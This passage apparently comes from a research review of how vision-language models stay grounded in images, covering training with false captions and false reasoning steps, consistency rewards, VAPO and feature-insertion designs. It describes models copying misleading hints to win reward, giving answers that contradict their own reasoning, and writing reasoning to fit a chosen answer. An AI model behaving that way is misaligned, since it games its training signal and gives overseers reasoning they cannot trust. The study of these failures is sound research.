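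Geometry involves a lot of calculation, and the models may have improved mainly at that. The experiment therefore shows that higher accuracy on visual problems is poor evidence that a model has learned to use the images, though it doesn't show that normal training teaches a model to ignore them. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) adds that under such rewards, explanations can become longer and more confident without being better grounded in the image. It recommends training on well-grounded examples before reinforcement learning.

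### Training on true and false hints

After testing models that others had trained, Zhao and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct themselves, using GRPO with eight replies per question. A reply earned 0.1 for following the required format and 1 if its answer was also correct.

The researchers compared three sets of training data. The first had 32,000 questions about spatial relations and 15,000 about counting. The second added 2,100 geometry problems. The third had the same questions as the second, but the researchers sometimes added a hint to the spatial and counting questions. There were four kinds of hint: a false caption, a true caption, a false start to the reasoning and a true start. Each of these questions had a 10% chance of getting each kind, and a 60% chance of appearing unchanged.

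Training includes true hints so that the model doesn't learn to reject every hint without checking the image. When half the hints are true, rejecting them all fails half the time. But following every hint is also right half the time, which beats guessing among four options, so training still rewards some trust in the text when the model can't read the image.

Training with hints improved accuracy much more with false captions than with false reasoning, even though the model was trained on both. With false captions, accuracy came close to its level on unchanged questions, while models trained without hints lost a good deal of accuracy. Accuracy on unchanged questions stayed about the same.

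Zhao and colleagues suggest that models tend strongly to continue reasoning that has already begun, but can set a caption aside as background. The replies of the model trained with hints fit this explanation. The model often began with a neutral plan and then described the scene afresh, which the researchers call resetting. In one picture, the caption falsely placed some books closer to the shelves than a lamp was. The model described where all three were and correctly chose the lamp as the closer object. It can begin this way when given a false caption, but an inserted false step replaces that beginning.

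Resetting did not always work, because the new description sometimes only paraphrased the false caption. The test hints also closely resembled the training hints, with captions that typically began "This is an image where". Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to other forms of false text, such as a confident argument from a user.

*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, 2026) aims more directly at recovery from wrong steps. Its method, VRRL, starts some training attempts from stored failures, which the model must then correct. It also randomly leaves the beginnings of attempts out of the training signal, so that the model learns from the recovery and not from the mistakes before it. Models trained with VRRL were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images than models trained with standard reinforcement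 learning or on examples of self-correction. This is encouraging, but correcting a typical failure may be easier than rejecting a false step that someone has chosen because it is plausible.

### Rewarding consistency

As Zhao and colleagues' models became more accurate, their answers tended to match their reasoning less often. Even on unchanged questions, the models increasingly gave correct answers that contradicted the conclusion of their reasoning. Training with hints did not stop this trend, though it did produce more consistent replies to questions with false captions than training on the other two sets of data.

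The researchers then changed the reward so that a correct answer counted only if it agreed with the reasoning. Another language model, Qwen3, read every reply during training to check this. The change kept accuracy and consistency from diverging. The rule doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model can satisfy it by writing reasoning to fit an answer it has already chosen. The models trained this way also relied too heavily on misleading text.

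Combining the consistency reward with the hints made training unstable, and the models' output often collapsed, though the combination might be expected to solve both problems. One test picture showed carrot sticks between hummus and chocolates, but the caption mentioned celery sticks. For the model trained with both, the entire reasoning was a copy of the caption, and it answered "celery sticks". The model trained with hints but without the consistency reward described orange, cylindrical items and answered correctly.

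The table shows which replies earn the full reward under each rule, and why copying can win.

| What the model does | True hint, either rule | False hint, answer only | False hint, answer and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the hint in its reasoning and answer | Yes | No | No |
| Repeats the hint but answers from the image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks the hint correctly and reports the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

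The consistency rule removes the reward for silently ignoring a false hint. To earn the full reward after a false hint, a model must check the hint properly, which this model could not do reliably. Copying a true hint still earns the full reward, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this pushed training towards copying.

GRPO may have made this worse, because it scores each reply relative to the others for the same question. If all eight replies to a question with a false hint fail in the same way, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When the hint is true, a reply that copies it gets a higher reward than one that checks the image and makes a mistake, so training favours copying.

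Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model they started from can't tell sound reasoning from unsound reasoning, and that these rewards can't teach it to. They describe the combined runs as early attempts on one 7-billion-parameter model, so another balance of rewards or a stronger model might do better. They also found that changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a run, sometimes affected the results more than changing the training data did. Small differences between their runs, such as the modest benefit of adding geometry problems, therefore deserve little weight.

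### When more reasoning makes a model see less

A reward could also depend on whether the model can still read the image while it reasons. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) first measured how accuracy changes as a model reasons. They interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer at once. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two tests that depend heavily on visual details, MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled most of the earlier gain.

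GPT-5 then sorted the errors made by Vision-R1, one of the models. It classed 55% as mistakes in perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% as mistakes in logic. Tian and colleagues report that the model could have avoided many of the perception errors by stopping earlier. However, they counted an error as avoidable if the model was right at any of the many points where they interrupted it, so a model that was guessing would have many chances to be right once. In a stricter check with a single interruption, the model was right in at most 8.8% of the error cases. With four interruptions, it was right at least once in 15.4%. These checks also leave out questions where further reasoning corrected a wrong answer, so the fall of about 2 points is a better estimate of the net harm.

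The researchers also tried two ways of redirecting the model's attention to the image, each at four points in the reasoning. Visual replay showed the model the image again at a smaller size, and the focus prompt inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back" into its reasoning. Attention to the image jumped after both. VLAA-Thinker's average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 51.7% to 52.3% with the focus prompt and to 53.2% with visual replay.

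The small effect of the reminder is consistent with VisualSwap, where a user's request to look again helped far more than the model's own announcement that it would. The advantage of replay is harder to interpret because the picture arrived in a user message, while the reminder was in the model's own turn. That difference may explain some of the benefit.

### A reward for judging claims about the image

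Tian and colleagues turned this into a training method called Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO). For every training image, GPT-5 wrote ten true and ten false claims about visible details. For a picture of a bus on a trailer, one true claim was that the number 1853 appeared on the back of the bus, and one false claim was that many of the bus's windows were shattered.

During training, the model first writes its reasoning as usual. The software then cuts a copy of that reasoning at 20 random points, adds a claim at each, and has the model judge it with a yes or a no. The score for the whole reply is

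R_perception = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(1.5 × aₖ / T)

Here sₖ is 1 if the model judges claim k correctly and 0 if it doesn't, aₖ is the position of the cut, and T is the length of the reasoning. A claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. If there are three claims, at the beginning, middle and end, their weights are 1, 2.12 and 4.48. A model that misjudges only the last claim scores 3.12 / 7.60 = 0.41, while one that misjudges only the first scores 6.60 / 7.60 = 0.87.

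Training adds a tenth of this score to the normal reward, but only if the final answer is correct. Without that condition, a model could raise its score by barely reasoning. The claims never appear in the reply that the model learns from, so training reinforces whatever reasoning leaves the model able to judge them.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 55.9% over ten benchmarks with VAPO and 51.5% with GRPO on the same data. Training took 19 hours and 14 minutes with VAPO and 18 hours and 46 minutes with GRPO. On six benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 68.8% with VAPO and 64.9% with GRPO. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in judging the claims fell almost to chance by the end of its reasoning. After training, it stayed at about 90% throughout.

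The researchers compared VAPO with several alternatives on six benchmarks. The baselines differ because most of these runs used a sample of 5,000 questions, and only the test of the attention reward used the full set.

| Alternative | GRPO | Alternative | VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for attention to the image | 51.6% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| Claims as extra training questions | 49.0% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
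| Claims that don't depend on visible details | 49.0% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| Claims related to the question | 49.0% | 50.6% | 52.5% |

Rewarding attention to the image had almost no effect, which is further evidence that a model can give an image more weight without using it better. Claims related to the question worked less well than unrelated ones. Tian and colleagues say this is probably because a model can judge related claims from its own reasoning instead of the image.

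That choice of claims may limit how much VAPO helps against false steps. GPT-5 wrote the claims without knowing the question, so a model that has just concluded there are four cups will usually have to judge something else, such as the colour of the table. It can earn the reward by seeing the rest of the picture clearly, without reconsidering the cups. The model is also asked to judge the false claims, whereas a false step looks like something it has already concluded. The benchmarks in these comparisons contain no inserted reasoning or false captions, so they don't show how much of VAPO's benefit would extend to overrides.

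### Putting image features into the reasoning

Some designs insert visual information into the reasoning itself. In *TVI-CoT* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model can write a special marker whenever it needs visual information. An added component then weights the visual tokens by their relevance to the current step, combines them into one vector and places it in the reasoning. The model then continues reasoning and can repeat the process later.

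In ordinary models, the visual tokens remain available at every step, so Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they present TVI-CoT as a solution for models that can't return to the image once they have begun to reason. TVI-CoT adds a selection of these tokens, chosen for the current step and placed next to the relevant text.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on about 150,000 examples with the relevant image regions marked. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 64.3% on MMMU, which has college-level questions, and from 56.4% to 60.2% on the MathVerse mathematics problems. The gain was 6.2 points on the MathVerse problems that appear entirely in the image, compared with 2.2 points on those that are mostly text. Replies took 12% longer.

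Some of this gain could come from the extra training examples. A fairer comparison is with a version that does all its looking before it reasons, which scored 58.9% on MMMU. More looking isn't always better. The model scored 62.3% with exactly one look per question and 56.4% with four, which is lower than before the training.

*Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserts separate pieces of the image instead of one blend. Its model, built on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, also writes a marker to request visual information. A retriever then searches an enlarged version of the picture, divided into 1,024 cells for a 512×512-pixel image, and inserts the features of up to eight cells. These features stay in the reasoning, so later steps can use them as they would a written note.

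This helps with things that are hard to put into words, such as which of many similar objects the model has already counted. The researchers tested it on counting objects in crowded scenes and matching the ends of tangled curves.

| Model | Counting | Tracing curves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Trained on the tasks, no inserted features | 7.4% | 53.1% |
| Visual Scaffolding | 66.4% | 72.5% |
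| GPT-5.5 | 22.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 57.2% |

The researchers trained their model on tens of thousands of similar pictures, so its lead over GPT-5.5 and Gemini doesn't show that it sees better in general. The version without inserted features is a better comparison, and the difference in counting is very large. But that version also lacked the features from the enlarged picture, so finer detail may explain part of the gain.

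### If the inserted features were false

Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong features by replacing the inserted ones with features from other cells of the same picture, leaving the original image in place. Counting accuracy fell from 55.48% to 2.38%, and accuracy on the curves fell from 59.44% to 2.78%. (The starting figures are lower than in the table because this test allowed up to 32 cells per request, which made the model less accurate.) Replacing only half the features lowered accuracy on the curves by 50 percentage points, while the replies stayed about as long and almost always had a valid form.

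Liu and colleagues found the reverse with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, where wrong close-ups had no significant effect because the models relied on their text. Visual Scaffolding makes the answer depend on visual evidence, but the model follows that evidence even when it is wrong and the correct picture is still in the context, so an override can happen without any false text. TVI-CoT has a similar weakness. When its regions were chosen at random, it scored 51.2% on MMMU, 7 points below the original model.

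The models' training probably contributes to this. During training, Shao and colleagues always inserted features from the correct cells, so their model had no need to check them, much like a model trained only on true captions. Mixing in wrong features might teach it to compare them with the original image, but Apple's results are a reason for caution, because training with false material helped less when that material was in the model's own reasoning, where these features also appear.

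The replaced features were not designed to suggest a particular wrong answer, so the test can't distinguish a model that was misled from one that was confused. A more precise test would add the features of one extra object and check whether the count goes up by exactly one.

A user can't type image features into a conversation, so they are harder to forge than sentences. But false text could still influence which features the model retrieves, because the retriever's choice depends on the preceding reasoning. If a false step refers to the wrong umbrella, the model may retrieve accurate features of that umbrella and answer the wrong question. If a false step calls a book a laptop but the retriever still selects the right place in the image, the book's features could help the model correct the error. Inserting false sentences while letting the model choose its own features would show which happens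 more often.

Errors of this kind would also be harder to find by reading the reasoning. Shao and colleagues replaced one set of features and let the model continue freely. In 33 of 96 curve problems, it wrote exactly the same words up to its next request but then selected different parts of the image. A developer could record which cells the model selects, but this would show only where the features came from, not how the model interpreted them.
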